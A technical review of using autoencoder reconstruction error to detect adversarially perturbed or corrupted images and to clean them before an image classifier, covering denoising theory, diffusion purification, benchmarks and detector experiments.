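# Autoencoder reconstruction error for detecting altered images and cleaning them before classification

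## Autoencoders, reconstruction error and the classifier behind them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and chooses the name of what it shows from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A computer sets the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, called weights, by working through labelled examples. A classifier trained only on ordinary pictures can do very well on new ordinary pictures and still fail on ones that are noisy, foggy or tampered with.

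An autoencoder is a neural network trained to copy its input through a restricted internal code. It has two uses in front of a classifier. If the copy differs a lot from the input, the input may be an altered image, meaning one changed from its original by accident or on purpose. The copy may also lack the alteration, in which case the classifier can receive it as a cleaned image. Neither use changes the classifier.

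### Encoder, code and decoder

A network takes in a picture as a list of numbers. A 28-by-28-pixel greyscale picture is a list of 784 brightness values, usually scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A colour picture has three values per pixel. In this report, x is the list and d is its length.

Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008) give the standard description of an autoencoder in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*. An encoder f turns the input x into a code f(x), typically a shorter list. A decoder g turns the code back into a list of the original length, called the reconstruction, r(x) = g(f(x)). In their version, the encoder and decoder are each a single layer that multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds a constant to each entry and squashes the results into the range from 0 to 1. Later autoencoders stack many such layers but keep the same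 encoder-decoder structure.

Training starts from random weights. The computer reconstructs some training images, adds up the squared differences between each image x and its reconstruction r(x), ‖x − r(x)‖² = Σ(xᵢ − r(x)ᵢ)², and adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the total. It repeats this many thousands of times. Training needs no labels because the target output for each image is the image itself.

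There is a trap in this. If the code is as long as the image, the network can reach zero error by copying every number straight through, and a perfect copier is useless here: it reproduces a tampered image as faithfully as an ordinary one. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, state what one wants instead, which is low error on new images of the familiar kind and high error on most other inputs. The older way to get it is a bottleneck, a code much shorter than the image. The network then has to drop something, and training pushes it to drop whatever contributes least to the training images. (Without the squashing step this amounts to principal component analysis, the classical statistical method that keeps only the few directions along which the data vary most.)

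### Training on noisy inputs

Vincent and colleagues changed the task without restricting the length of the code. A denoising autoencoder receives a damaged version of each training image and learns to reconstruct the undamaged original. Each image is damaged anew every time it is used in training. The 2008 experiments set a fixed share of the pixels to zero. *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders* (Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues, 2010) also used Gaussian noise, which shifts every value by a small random amount drawn from a bell curve, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white.

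Copying the input no longer minimises the error when a network is trained to remove noise. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, a network that returns its input unchanged has an average squared error of dσ² per image, where d is the number of values in the image. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the error from copying is about 31 at σ = 0.1, the level that Li, Teh and colleagues (2026) used for their denoising autoencoder in *Data-Efficient Classifier Pretraining Through Diffusion Models*. To do better, the network has to distinguish the picture from the noise, which it can only do by using regularities in the pictures, such as the way neighbouring pixels tend to agree and edges tend to continue. Vincent and colleagues therefore conclude that such a network "cannot learn the identity", even with a code longer than the image. However, the error from copying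 shrinks with the square of σ, so a network trained on very faint noise can still come close to copying its input.

Denoising also has a geometric interpretation. Almost no list of 784 numbers looks like a handwritten digit. The lists that do are thought to lie on or near a thin curved surface, called a manifold, in the space of all possible lists. Random damage nearly always moves an image off this surface, so a network that learns to undo the damage learns to move points back towards it, and so towards more probable images. Vincent and colleagues say they used denoising only as a training exercise to learn good internal codes for classifiers, rather than as a way to clean pictures.

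A denoising autoencoder trains at one fixed noise level, as Li and colleagues point out, while a diffusion model trains across a continuous range, from slight noise to almost pure noise. The diffusion model's training input is x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε, where ε is Gaussian noise and ᾱ_t falls from near 1 towards 0 as the step number t rises, so later steps contain less of the picture and more noise. The network receives x_t and t and, in most current models, estimates the noise ε instead of the clean picture. *Back to Basics* (Li and He, 2025) argues that this choice matters a good deal for training, but either estimate can be calculated from the other. For example, subtracting the estimated noise from x_t and rescaling gives an estimate of the clean picture. To generate a new image, one starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. *Deconstructing Denoising Diffusion Models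 for Self-Supervised Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes these models as denoising autoencoders that remove multiple levels of noise, which makes them the modern successors of the 2008 design. They can also clean an existing image by adding some noise to it and then removing noise in steps, which is called diffusion purification.

### From an error to a decision

The reconstruction error of an image x is the distance between x and the autoencoder's copy of it, r(x), so E(x) = ‖x − r(x)‖. *MagNet* (Meng, 2017) was the first well-known system to use both this error and the copy.

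For example, the system might receive a small, grainy photograph of a truck. The autoencoder reads the photograph's 3,072 values and outputs 3,072 new ones, and the detector computes the reconstruction error E(x) from the differences. If E(x) is above a threshold, the system rejects the photograph without labeling it (a designer might have it sent to a person instead). If E(x) is below the threshold, the system discards the photograph and passes the autoencoder's output to the classifier, which labels it like any other picture.

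Meng's procedure sets the threshold using only unaltered images. The designer reserves some of these images for validation, decides what share of false alarms the application can tolerate, and makes the threshold as low as that share permits. With 5,000 validation images and a tolerance of 1%, the threshold is just low enough for 50 of them to exceed it. Because the procedure uses no altered images, the detector is not tied to any particular kind of alteration, but there is also no guarantee that it will catch the kind it encounters.

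Meng intended the two halves of the system to handle different images. Images far from anything ordinary should give a large reconstruction error, so the detector rejects them. Images that are only slightly off should pass the detector and lose their alteration when the autoencoder copies them. The system is named after a magnet, which pulls in nearby iron filings and leaves distant ones where they are. Real alterations need not divide this way, however. A slight alteration may survive the copying, and the autoencoder may blur away detail that the classifier needs in an unaltered image.

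### Why the classifier fails

A non-robust classifier is one trained only on ordinary images. It assigns a label to any set of pixel values, and when the input is unlike anything in its training set, that label is an extrapolation.

An image can be altered by natural corruption, such as noise, blur, fog, compression and other damage not aimed at the classifier, or by an adversarial perturbation, a small change computed to make the classifier err. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could make a network misclassify an image with a hardly perceptible change, by searching for the change that most increased the network's error. The same change could also cause a second network, trained on different images, to misclassify the image. An attacker may therefore need access only to a stand-in for the classifier. The problem persists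 more than a decade later, as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reports for convolutional networks, a standard type for images.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the large effect of such small changes to the networks' largely linear behaviour. Suppose a classifier's score for "truck" were a weighted sum of the 3,072 pixel values, Σwᵢxᵢ. An attacker who moves every value by a tiny amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, shifts the score by ε·Σ|wᵢ|, because all the changes add up. If the directions are random instead, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical shift is only ε·√(Σwᵢ²). For weights of similar size, the attacker's shift is about 55 times (√3,072) larger than the random one. Real networks aren't weighted sums, but they are close enough over short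 distances for attacks built on this idea to work.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as the classifier's average accuracy over the kinds of damage it is likely to meet, and adversarial robustness as its accuracy under the worst change within a fixed budget. An attacker can also adapt to an autoencoder placed in front of the classifier, whereas a natural corruption such as fog does not. An unaware attacker computes the perturbation against the classifier alone, while an informed attacker also accounts for the autoencoder, using either its weights or a trained copy.

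### The test images

This research repeatedly uses three image datasets. MNIST contains 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits in ten classes. CIFAR-10 contains 32 × 32 pixel colour photographs, also in ten classes. ImageNet's standard benchmark has 1,000 classes and much larger photographs. Meng's unprotected classifiers correctly classified 99.4% of MNIST images and 90.6% of CIFAR-10 images, which was near the best at the time. MNIST is about the easiest dataset for an autoencoder because its images are plain strokes on an empty background, so success on it is weak evidence that a method will work on photographs.

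For natural corruption the usual test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made by applying 15 kinds of artificial damage to ImageNet's validation images.

| Group | Corruption and where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian (low light), shot (the discrete nature of light), impulse (bit errors) |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion (a moving camera), zoom (a camera approaching fast) |
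| Weather | snow, frost on the lens, fog, brightness (changing daylight) |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each kind of corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 versions of the test. The creators also supply four spare corruptions, one per group, so some papers count 19 kinds. They offer a small-image edition called CIFAR-10-C as well. They ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how a classifier handles damage it was not trained on.

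Their results show that, at least by 2019, better classifiers alone had not solved the problem. ResNet-50, a widely used network, made on average about 77% as many errors on the damaged images as AlexNet, a network from 2012. But ResNet-50 was also far better on clean images, and the damage added almost as many errors as it did for AlexNet. At severity 5, the top of the scale, there may be little left for any cleaner to restore, and *SwordBench* (2026) leaves that level out because the damage often hides the object.

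### How large is a perturbation?

Researchers measure the size of a perturbation, the list δ of changes to the pixel values, in three main ways. The L1 size is the sum of the absolute changes. The L2 size is the straight-line distance, √(Σδᵢ²). The L∞ ("L-infinity") size is the largest change to any single value. The same formulas measure reconstruction error. L1 error is more sensitive to many small differences, while L2 error is more sensitive to a few large ones. Meng ran one detector with L1 error and another with L2.

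*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of classifiers that resist attack, sets the perturbation budgets that most papers use. These are 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L∞ on ImageNet. Screens usually show 256 brightness levels, so 8/255 means that no pixel value changes by more than eight levels.

On a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation that uses the whole 8/255 budget on every value has an L2 size of about 1.7, while Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 has an L2 size of about 5.5. Ordinary noise can therefore move an image about three times as far from the original as the strongest attack in the standard test. Other things being equal, the attack is harder than the noise for a distance-based detector to catch.

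### Measures of success

The false positive rate is the share of unaltered images that the detector wrongly flags, and the detection rate is the share of altered images that it catches. Lowering the threshold raises both, so the false positive rate means little without the detection rate. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen altered image gets a larger error than a randomly chosen unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. A detector with a high AUROC can still have a poor detection rate at the very low false positive rates that a working system needs.

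This defence loses some accuracy on unaltered images because they too pass through the detector or the cleaner. Other defences also lose accuracy on these images, including the main alternative, adversarial training, which retrains the classifier on attacked images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones. The most robust on CIFAR-10 classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, against 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. Some of that gap comes from differences in network design, but the average loss on CIFAR-10 under the L∞ budget is still about 7.6 points when the designs are matched, though the match is often only approximate.

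Robust accuracy is the share of images still classified correctly under a stated attack. Bunzel's most robust CIFAR-10 classifier scores 75.28% at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The strict definition covers every perturbation within the budget, which nobody can check for a large network, so researchers run attacks and count the images still classified correctly. Croce and colleagues stress that this gives only an upper bound, since a weak attack makes a defence look strong. They originally barred defences with random steps from their leaderboard because standard attacks handle them badly. That rule applies to diffusion purification, which adds random noise.

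Papers on detect-and-clean systems sometimes count correct decisions differently. Meng counts a decision on an adversarial image as correct if the classifier labels the image correctly or the detector rejects it. That is reasonable for a system where rejecting an image is acceptable, but a score of 99% may come from excellent cleaning or from a detector that rejects nearly every attacked image while the cleaner restores almost none.

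## Theory: what the error measures and what reconstruction removes

The output of a well-trained denoising autoencoder can be described exactly, which helps explain how a detector can succeed where the cleaner fails. The description covers both uses because the reconstruction error is the distance between the input and the output, and the cleaned image is the output itself.

### The ideal output is an average

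Let x₀ be an ordinary image and x = x₀ + n its noisy version, where n is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every value. Training lowers the average of ‖r(x) − x₀‖², but the network receives only x, and many originals could have produced it.

Take one particular x, and let m be the average of all the originals that could have led to it, each weighted by its probability. For any output r, the average squared distance to those originals is

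‖r − m‖² + (average of ‖x₀ − m‖²).

Only the first term depends on r, and it is zero when r = m. A network with unlimited capacity can make this choice separately for every x. The ideal denoising autoencoder therefore outputs the average original image given the noisy one:

r\*(x) = ∫ x₀ p(x₀) q(x − x₀) dx₀ ÷ ∫ p(x₀) q(x − x₀) dx₀

Here p is the density of ordinary images, which is high where such images are common, and q is the bell curve of the noise. An original gets a large weight if images like it are common and it is close enough to x that noise of this strength could plausibly turn it into x. *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* (Alain and Bengio, 2012) proves an equivalent formula for any σ.

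Autoencoders blur images partly because the output with the lowest expected squared error is an average of the possible images, which may not be a good image itself. If a smudged digit has an 80% chance of being a 3 and a 20% chance of being an 8, that average is a 3 with the missing strokes of the 8 in faint grey.

### From the average to the score

Alain and Bengio's best-known result concerns faint noise. Substituting x₀ = x − n into the formula, and using the fact that n and −n are equally likely, gives

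r\*(x) = x + (average of n·p(x + n)) ÷ (average of p(x + n)),

where the averages run over the noise. For small n, p(x + n) is close to p(x) plus the sum of each noise value times the slope of p in that direction. The list of those slopes is the gradient, ∇p(x). In the numerator, n·p(x) averages to zero because the noise is positive as often as negative. The slope terms average to σ²∇p(x), because the noise values are independent of one another and each has variance σ². The denominator is close to p(x). Since ∇p(x)/p(x) is the same thing as ∇log p(x), the result is

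r\*(x) = x + σ² ∇log p(x) + o(σ²),

where o(σ²) stands for a remainder that becomes negligible beside σ² as σ shrinks. The term ∇log p(x) is the score of the data. It points in the direction in which images become more probable fastest. Nobody tells the network what p is, yet anyone can recover the score from a trained network by subtracting the input from the output and dividing by σ².

Alain and Bengio checked this on a one-dimensional density simple enough to solve numerically on a grid of 1,000 points. As they lowered σ from 1.00 to 0.06, the recovered score approached the true one.

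There is also an exact version, Tweedie's formula, which needs no small-noise limit. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph, states it as r\*(x) = x + σ² ∇log p_σ(x) for the kind of noise used here. The only change is that p_σ, the density of the noisy images, replaces p. It is p blurred by the noise. At any noise level, then, the reconstruction error of the ideal autoencoder is

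E(x) = σ² ‖∇log p_σ(x)‖.

### Low error in improbable places

The reconstruction error measures how steeply the density changes at an image, not how high the density is there. The error is therefore zero wherever the density is flat, which includes the peaks, where ordinary images are, but also the bottoms of the valleys between them.

Suppose one-dimensional data form two equal clusters centred on −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. At 0, the density is less than a hundred-thousandth of its peak value. But an input at 0 is equally likely to have come from either cluster, so the average of its possible originals is 0 and the reconstruction error is zero.

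Alain and Bengio found the same effect in a trained network. They generated 10,000 points along a spiral in a plane and trained a denoising autoencoder on them with σ = 0.01. The error was close to zero on the spiral and also halfway between its arms, where there was no data. The reconstruction moves points on one side of the halfway line towards the inner arm and points on the other side towards the outer arm, so the step must shrink to zero in between. The same reasoning applies wherever a gap separates two kinds of ordinary image.

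This contradicted an earlier view that reconstruction error is an energy, a quantity that is low only where images are probable. In Alain and Bengio's analysis, the error instead approximates the size of the energy's slope. They trace the earlier view to work from 2008, and Bengio acknowledges in *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) that he had held it himself.

The earlier reading of error as a sign of low density has some support. *Neural Image Compression* (2023) describes the inverse relation between error and density as widely observed, and *On the relation between statistical learning and perceptual distances* (2021) points out that the size of a Gaussian distribution's score rises as probability falls. When the data have a single peak, a large error is some evidence that an image is unusual. Even then, the error can rank images wrongly if the data vary more in some directions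 than in others, as photographs do.

### An example with two coordinates

Suppose an image had only two coordinates, u and v, loosely representing broad shape and fine texture. Across ordinary images, each coordinate follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for u and 0.05 for v.

For Gaussian data, the ideal denoiser keeps a fixed share of each coordinate, s²/(s² + σ²), where s is that coordinate's standard deviation. Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*, describe σ² as a threshold, because the denoiser retains directions whose variance is well above σ² and shrinks away those whose variance is well below it. With σ = 0.1, it keeps 99% of u (s = 1) and 20% of v (s = 0.05). The reconstruction error is the part it removes, about 1% of u and 80% of v. An image at u = 3 and an image at v = 0.15 are equally improbable,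 since each is three standard deviations out, but their errors are 0.03 and 0.12.

Suppose the classifier answers "yes" if u + 5v is positive. The clean image is (0.2, 0), which scores 0.2 and is labelled "yes". Ordinary images typically have a reconstruction error of about 0.04, and a threshold of about 0.10 would give the detector a 1% false positive rate.

Now an attacker sets v to −0.06. The classifier's score falls to 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 and the label flips to "no". The denoiser outputs (0.198, −0.012), which scores 0.138, so cleaning restores the "yes". But the error is only 0.048. Roughly a quarter of ordinary images have a larger error, so any threshold low enough to catch this image would flag them too and be unusable.

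Setting v to −0.3 has the opposite outcome. The error is 0.24, about six times the typical value, and the detector easily flags the image. The denoiser again removes 80% of the change, but the output (0.198, −0.06) still scores −0.102, so the label stays wrong.

If the attacker instead moves u from 0.2 to −0.1, the error is 0.001 and the cleaned score is −0.099. The detector passes the image and the cleaner leaves it almost unchanged. These failures are unavoidable, because (−0.1, 0) is an ordinary "no" image with no sign that it was once a "yes".

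Detection can succeed when repair fails, and vice versa, because the error measures what the denoiser removes, while the classifier acts on what remains. The denoiser may remove a lot and still leave enough of the alteration to mislead the classifier, or remove only a little and still correct the classification. Methods that clean an image by changing it until its expected error is low have the same limit, since the nearest low-error image may have the wrong label.

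### A thousand fine details

Real images have thousands of coordinates, which changes what a detector can catch. Suppose we replace v with 1,000 coordinates that each behave as v did, and the classifier uses u and one of them. Each of the 1,000 adds (0.8 × 0.05)² = 0.0016 on average to the squared error of an ordinary image. The total is about 1.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.07 across images.

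Setting the classifier's fine coordinate to −0.3 now adds 0.058 to the squared error, which is less than the error's ordinary variation. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector catches this change only about one time in twenty, although it was easy to flag when there were only two coordinates. Cleaning still fails to repair it.

By contrast, faint noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in every coordinate doubles the squared error to about 3.2, more than twenty standard deviations above normal, even though no single coordinate has moved by an unusual amount. For an image with u = 0.2 and zero in the fine coordinate that the classifier uses, cleaning reduces the chance that this noise flips the label from about 22% to about 0.25%.

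The detector combines all directions into one sum, whereas the denoiser shrinks each direction separately. Small changes in many directions accumulate in the sum, but a precisely aimed attack can make a larger change in one direction and still be hard to detect. Real attacks on photographs usually change nearly every pixel value a little. In *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked a batch of CIFAR-10 images with budgets from 0 to 8/255 and found that the size of the score, measured with a trained network, rose steadily with the budget. The theory therefore allows such attacks to be detected, provided that the rise is large compared with the spread among clean images.

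### When cleaning restores the label

Let δ be the alteration, so that the system receives x₀ + δ. The cleaned image differs from the original for two reasons: some of the alteration remains, and the autoencoder would have changed the original anyway. The distance between the cleaned image and the original is at most the sum of the two effects. Let the classifier's margin at x₀ be the distance from x₀ to the nearest image with a different label. Cleaning is then certain to restore the label if

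‖r(x₀ + δ) − r(x₀)‖ + ‖r(x₀) − x₀‖ < margin(x₀).

The remaining alteration plus the detail lost in reconstruction must be smaller than the margin. *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise* (2026) uses the same fact in another setting, where a changed input can be misclassified only if the change exceeds the margin.

With two coordinates, the margin of the clean image (0.2, 0) is 0.2/√26, or about 0.039. For v = −0.06, the remaining alteration is 0.012 and the lost detail is 0.002, so their sum is well inside the margin. The remaining alteration alone exceeds the margin for v = −0.3, where it is 0.06, and for the move along u, where it is about 0.3.

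The detail lost, ‖r(x₀) − x₀‖, is the reconstruction error of the unaltered image x₀. Losing more detail uses up more of the classifier's margin and raises the background error from which the detector must distinguish altered images.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it can be far too strict for real images. With 1,000 fine coordinates, reconstruction removes detail of size about 1.26 from an ordinary image, roughly thirty times the margin. The label usually stays the same because the classifier gives no weight to 999 of those coordinates. The outcome depends on how much reconstruction changes the image in the directions the classifier uses, so two autoencoders with the same reconstruction error can differ considerably in how well they clean images.

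### Why cleaning can help at all

Processing an image cannot add information about what it shows. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove that with two classes, no processing can lower the error rate of the optimal classifier, which always picks the more probable label given the image. Cleaning can therefore help only a classifier that falls short of this optimum.

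Turgeman and Tirer regard it as trivial that processing altered images helps a fixed classifier if it brings them closer to the training data. Their theorem covers a less obvious case, in which the images are unaltered but the classifier has seen too few examples. They model two classes as Gaussian clouds and assign each image to the nearer of the two estimated centres. Discarding directions that do not separate the classes then lowers their approximate error rate for any finite number of training images. With 100 training images per class, 3,072 values per image and centres four standard deviations apart, their formula gives an error rate of about 18%. Reducing the images to 100 well-chosen values lowers it to 3%, close to the optimum of 2.3%. However, they retrain the classifier on the processed images, unlike a defence that leaves it unchanged.

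In the two-coordinate example, the effect of cleaning on ordinary images depends on whether the classifier's weight on v is a mistake. If the true label is the sign of u, that weight is a mistake, and cleaning reduces the share of ordinary images the classifier mislabels from 7.8% to 1.6%. If the true label is the sign of u + 5v, the classifier is perfect, and the same denoiser makes it mislabel 6.2% of ordinary images. So cleaning can reduce errors on ordinary images, but only when the discarded detail was misleading the classifier.

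### Choosing the noise level

The noise level σ used in training sets how strongly the autoencoder cleans. In the two-coordinate example, raising it removes more of v:

| σ | Share of v kept | v = −0.06 repaired? | v = −0.3 repaired? | Ordinary images whose label changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 74% | no | no | 2.0% |
| 0.05 | 50% | yes | no | 3.8% |
| 0.10 | 20% | yes | no | 6.2% |
| 0.15 | 10% | yes | yes | 7.0% |

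Stronger cleaning repairs larger alterations but discards more of the image. No value of σ repairs the move along u, because the ideal denoiser never changes the sign of u.

Diffusion purification can also cause errors because it adds noise before removing any. Adding noise of σ = 0.1 to the clean image (0.2, 0) and then applying the ideal denoiser once would give the wrong label about 8% of the time. The added noise is still useful, because a denoiser works best on inputs that contain the noise it was trained on. Random noise also makes it possible to certify a radius, which means proving that no perturbation up to that size changes the label.

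Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, tried to state the trade-off as a theorem. With high probability, and provided that the network's score estimates stay below a fixed size, the distance between the cleaned image and the original is at most

‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1)·C + γ·C_s,

where γ grows with the amount of noise added, C is at least √(2d) for an image with d values, and C_s depends on the limit on the score estimates. The last two terms capture the cost of the noise. But the perturbation δ appears at full size however much noise one adds, so the bound is smallest when there is no cleaning at all. It is also loose. If the noise makes up a tenth of the variance (ᾱ = 0.9), the middle term alone is about 26 for a CIFAR-10 image. Even on the doubled pixel scale that diffusion models commonly use, the strongest attack in the standard test has a size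 of only about 3.5.

Nie and colleagues rely on a separate theorem to argue that noise helps. Under this theorem, adding more noise never makes the distributions of attacked and clean images easier to tell apart. The theorem applies to whole collections of images, so it does not guarantee that any particular image recovers its label. Their conclusion that there is a "sweet spot" between too little and too much noise is plausible, but it rests more on experiments than on the two theorems.

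Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, added noise to 10,000 ImageNet pictures, removed it with a diffusion model, and compared a trained classifier's internal activations on the results and the originals. Low-level features changed gradually as the noise increased. The class stayed stable at first, then changed abruptly about halfway through the model's 1,000 noise steps. Beyond that point, the model could turn a dog into a jaguar that kept the dog's paws and ears. With too much noise, a single-step autoencoder outputs a blurred average, whereas a diffusion model can output a sharp picture of something else, which a classifier may well mislabel with high confidence.

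The range of usable noise levels can be narrow. In one example from *Divide and Conquer* (2025), purification at a noise level of 0.2 left part of the adversarial perturbation in place, and at 0.4 it changed what the picture showed. The best level also differs between images. Sun and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 dog that a classifier labels "dog" after purification at 60 steps but "frog" after 100. For another image they show, 100 steps are too few. *NADD* (2026) still describes the trade-off between removing the perturbation and preserving the image as the limit on how well existing purification methods withstand stronger attacks.

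### What the ideal case leaves out

The small-noise theorem holds at each image separately, and how small σ must be can differ from one image to the next. Alain and Bengio themselves called the reliance on vanishing noise "troubling". Tweedie's formula does not rely on vanishing noise, but it describes the blurred density p_σ, whose peaks and valleys can be in different places from those of the original density. In the example with two clusters at −1 and 1, the blurred density has a single peak at 0 once σ reaches about 1, even though there was almost no data there. A denoiser trained at that noise level moves every input towards 0.

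Both results also assume Gaussian noise that is independent of the image. *Energy-Tweedie* (2025) gives a more general formula for other kinds of additive noise, but it no longer contains the simple step along the score. Fog and blur are not additive noise of this kind, and an attacker's perturbation is not independent of the image because it is computed from it. The ideal denoiser still outputs the average original as if Gaussian noise had caused the damage, which can be a poor guess when something else did.

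The formulas also assume perfect training, which is a stronger assumption still. They describe the best possible output at every input, but a network learns only from the inputs it receives, and with faint noise those all lie close to ordinary images. Alain and Bengio show a network trained on the spiral data with too little noise. Near the spiral it behaved as the theory predicts, but further out its steps were erratic, and some could lead to false resting points far from any data. They report that training with enough strong noise usually removed the problem. Autoencoders can also copy some inputs far from the data almost perfectly, a failure that *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (2021) analyses as "outlier reconstruction".

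Limited data and limited training time mostly affect the fine details. Even the best linear denoiser depends on knowing how much the data vary in each direction, and *Precise Performance of Linear Denoisers in the Proportional Regime* (2026) explains that this may be impossible to estimate accurately without far more images than values per image. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, only about 16 for each value in an image. Wang and Pehlevan show that a one-layer linear denoiser learns high-variance directions first. By their formula, with the numbers from the two-coordinate example, it would approach the right share of u about 80 times faster than the right share of v. An attack on v would therefore change the coordinate that the denoiser had learned least well. They found the same ordering in deep fully connected networks, but convolutional networks, which are more common for images, learned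 many directions at nearly the same time.

The Gaussian example approximates real diffusion models at high noise levels, where *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models* (2024) finds that the learned scores are close to those of a single Gaussian fitted to the data. At low noise levels the approximation is worse, and the shares that a denoiser keeps vary from image to image.

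The theorem covers denoising autoencoders and a close relative that penalises sensitivity to the input, but not a plain autoencoder whose only restriction is a short code. Alain and Bengio expected their analysis to extend to other regularised autoencoders, but did not prove it. Their intuition was that an autoencoder trained to copy the training images accurately, while being pushed in any way towards a constant output, should move its inputs towards the data. *Distributional Autoencoders Know the Score* (Leban, 2025) proves a link to the score for one newer type of autoencoder with a short code, but the result concerns which images share a code and gives no formula for the reconstruction error.

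## Experiments on detecting altered images by reconstruction error

The easiest task for an error threshold is spotting an image of a completely different kind from the training data. In *Autoencoder Watchdog Outlier Detection for Classifiers*, Bui and Marks (2021) built a detector for this, the Neural Network Watchdog. Their motivating example is a classifier trained on kittens and puppies, which will label a picture of a kumquat as one or the other. They trained a small convolutional autoencoder on 50,000 MNIST digits, then measured its error on 10,000 new digits and 10,000 clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST, which are also 28 × 28 and greyscale. The L2 error, which can range from 0 to 28 for images of this size, averaged about 2.4 for the digits and 7.9 for the clothes. Bui and Marks plot detections against false alarms, but they give no AUROC and leave the choice of threshold to the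 user.

They describe a flag as sufficient but not necessary for an anomaly, because an unrelated image may happen to lie close to the surface the autoencoder has learned. "Sufficient" is a little strong, since any usable threshold also flags some ordinary digits, but unrelated images with low error turned out to be a bigger problem than these false flags.

Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022) compared detectors on 15 pairs of datasets in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*. When they trained a plain autoencoder on SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers, its error separated CIFAR-10 photographs from new house numbers with an AUROC of 0.994. When they trained the autoencoder on CIFAR-10 instead and tested it with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the AUROC was 0.032, because the house numbers almost always had smaller errors than CIFAR-10 photographs.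 House numbers are easy to copy because they are mostly plain shapes on plain backgrounds. A high AUROC on one pair of datasets may therefore show only that the unfamiliar images were harder to copy.

### Rebuilding the image as the class the classifier named

An adversarial photograph of a cat that a classifier labels "dog" still looks like a cat, so an autoencoder trained on both animals may reconstruct it well. Class-conditional reconstruction addresses this by rebuilding the image as a member of the class that the classifier predicted. A cat rebuilt as a dog should have a high reconstruction error.

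*DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) proposed using reconstruction error to detect altered images in capsule networks, which are classifiers whose last layer has a separate group of numbers, called a capsule, for each class. The numbers in a capsule describe how the object appears in the image. A second network reconstructs the image from the predicted class's capsule alone, and the detector compares the reconstruction with the input.

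Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) tested the method more fully in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*. They set the threshold so that 5% of unaltered validation images were wrongly flagged. They also built two versions from ordinary convolutional networks. One reconstructs the image from the part of the last hidden layer assigned to the predicted class, and the other uses the whole layer.

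Qin and colleagues mainly measure the undetected rate, the share of attacked images that both fool the classifier and pass the detector. One attack they tested was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps, each in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. On MNIST, an attacker unaware of the detector used PGD to make the capsule network output a chosen wrong label 86% of the time, and the detector caught every one of these images. However, PGD could change each pixel by up to 0.3, about ten times the usual limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and large changes are easier to detect. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that works, was more successful. When any wrong label counted as a success, it fooled all three classifiers on every image. The undetected rate was 19% for the capsule network and 28% for the class-conditional convolutional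 network, but 63% for the version that used the whole layer, so knowing which class the classifier chose clearly helps the detector.

Qin and colleagues also acknowledge limits to the method. The Carlini–Wagner attack on images of house numbers went undetected most often, and the researchers suggest that pixel distance is a poorer guide to visual similarity in colour images. Much of an ImageNet photograph is background, which a description of the named object cannot be expected to reproduce. The redrawing network also works from the classifier's hidden layer, so a designer can't simply place it in front of an existing classifier.

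Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti (2021), in *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?*, avoided this last limit. They left a standard classifier unchanged and trained a conditional variational autoencoder beside it. A variational autoencoder encodes each image as a distribution over possible codes instead of a single code, and its training pushes these distributions towards a common bell curve. The conditional version also receives a class label, and here each class had its own encoder and decoder weights. The detector compares a new image's reconstruction error with those of the training images and flags the image if very few of the training errors are as large.

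Kalaria and colleagues wanted the detector to ignore harmless noise while catching attacks. For the noise test, they shifted each pixel value by a random amount within a fixed limit.

| Alteration | AUROC, MNIST | AUROC, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| One gradient step, L∞ budget | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| One gradient step, L2 budget | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| PGD | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.98 | 0.86 |
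| DeepFool (steps towards the nearest class boundary) | 0.96 | 0.75 |

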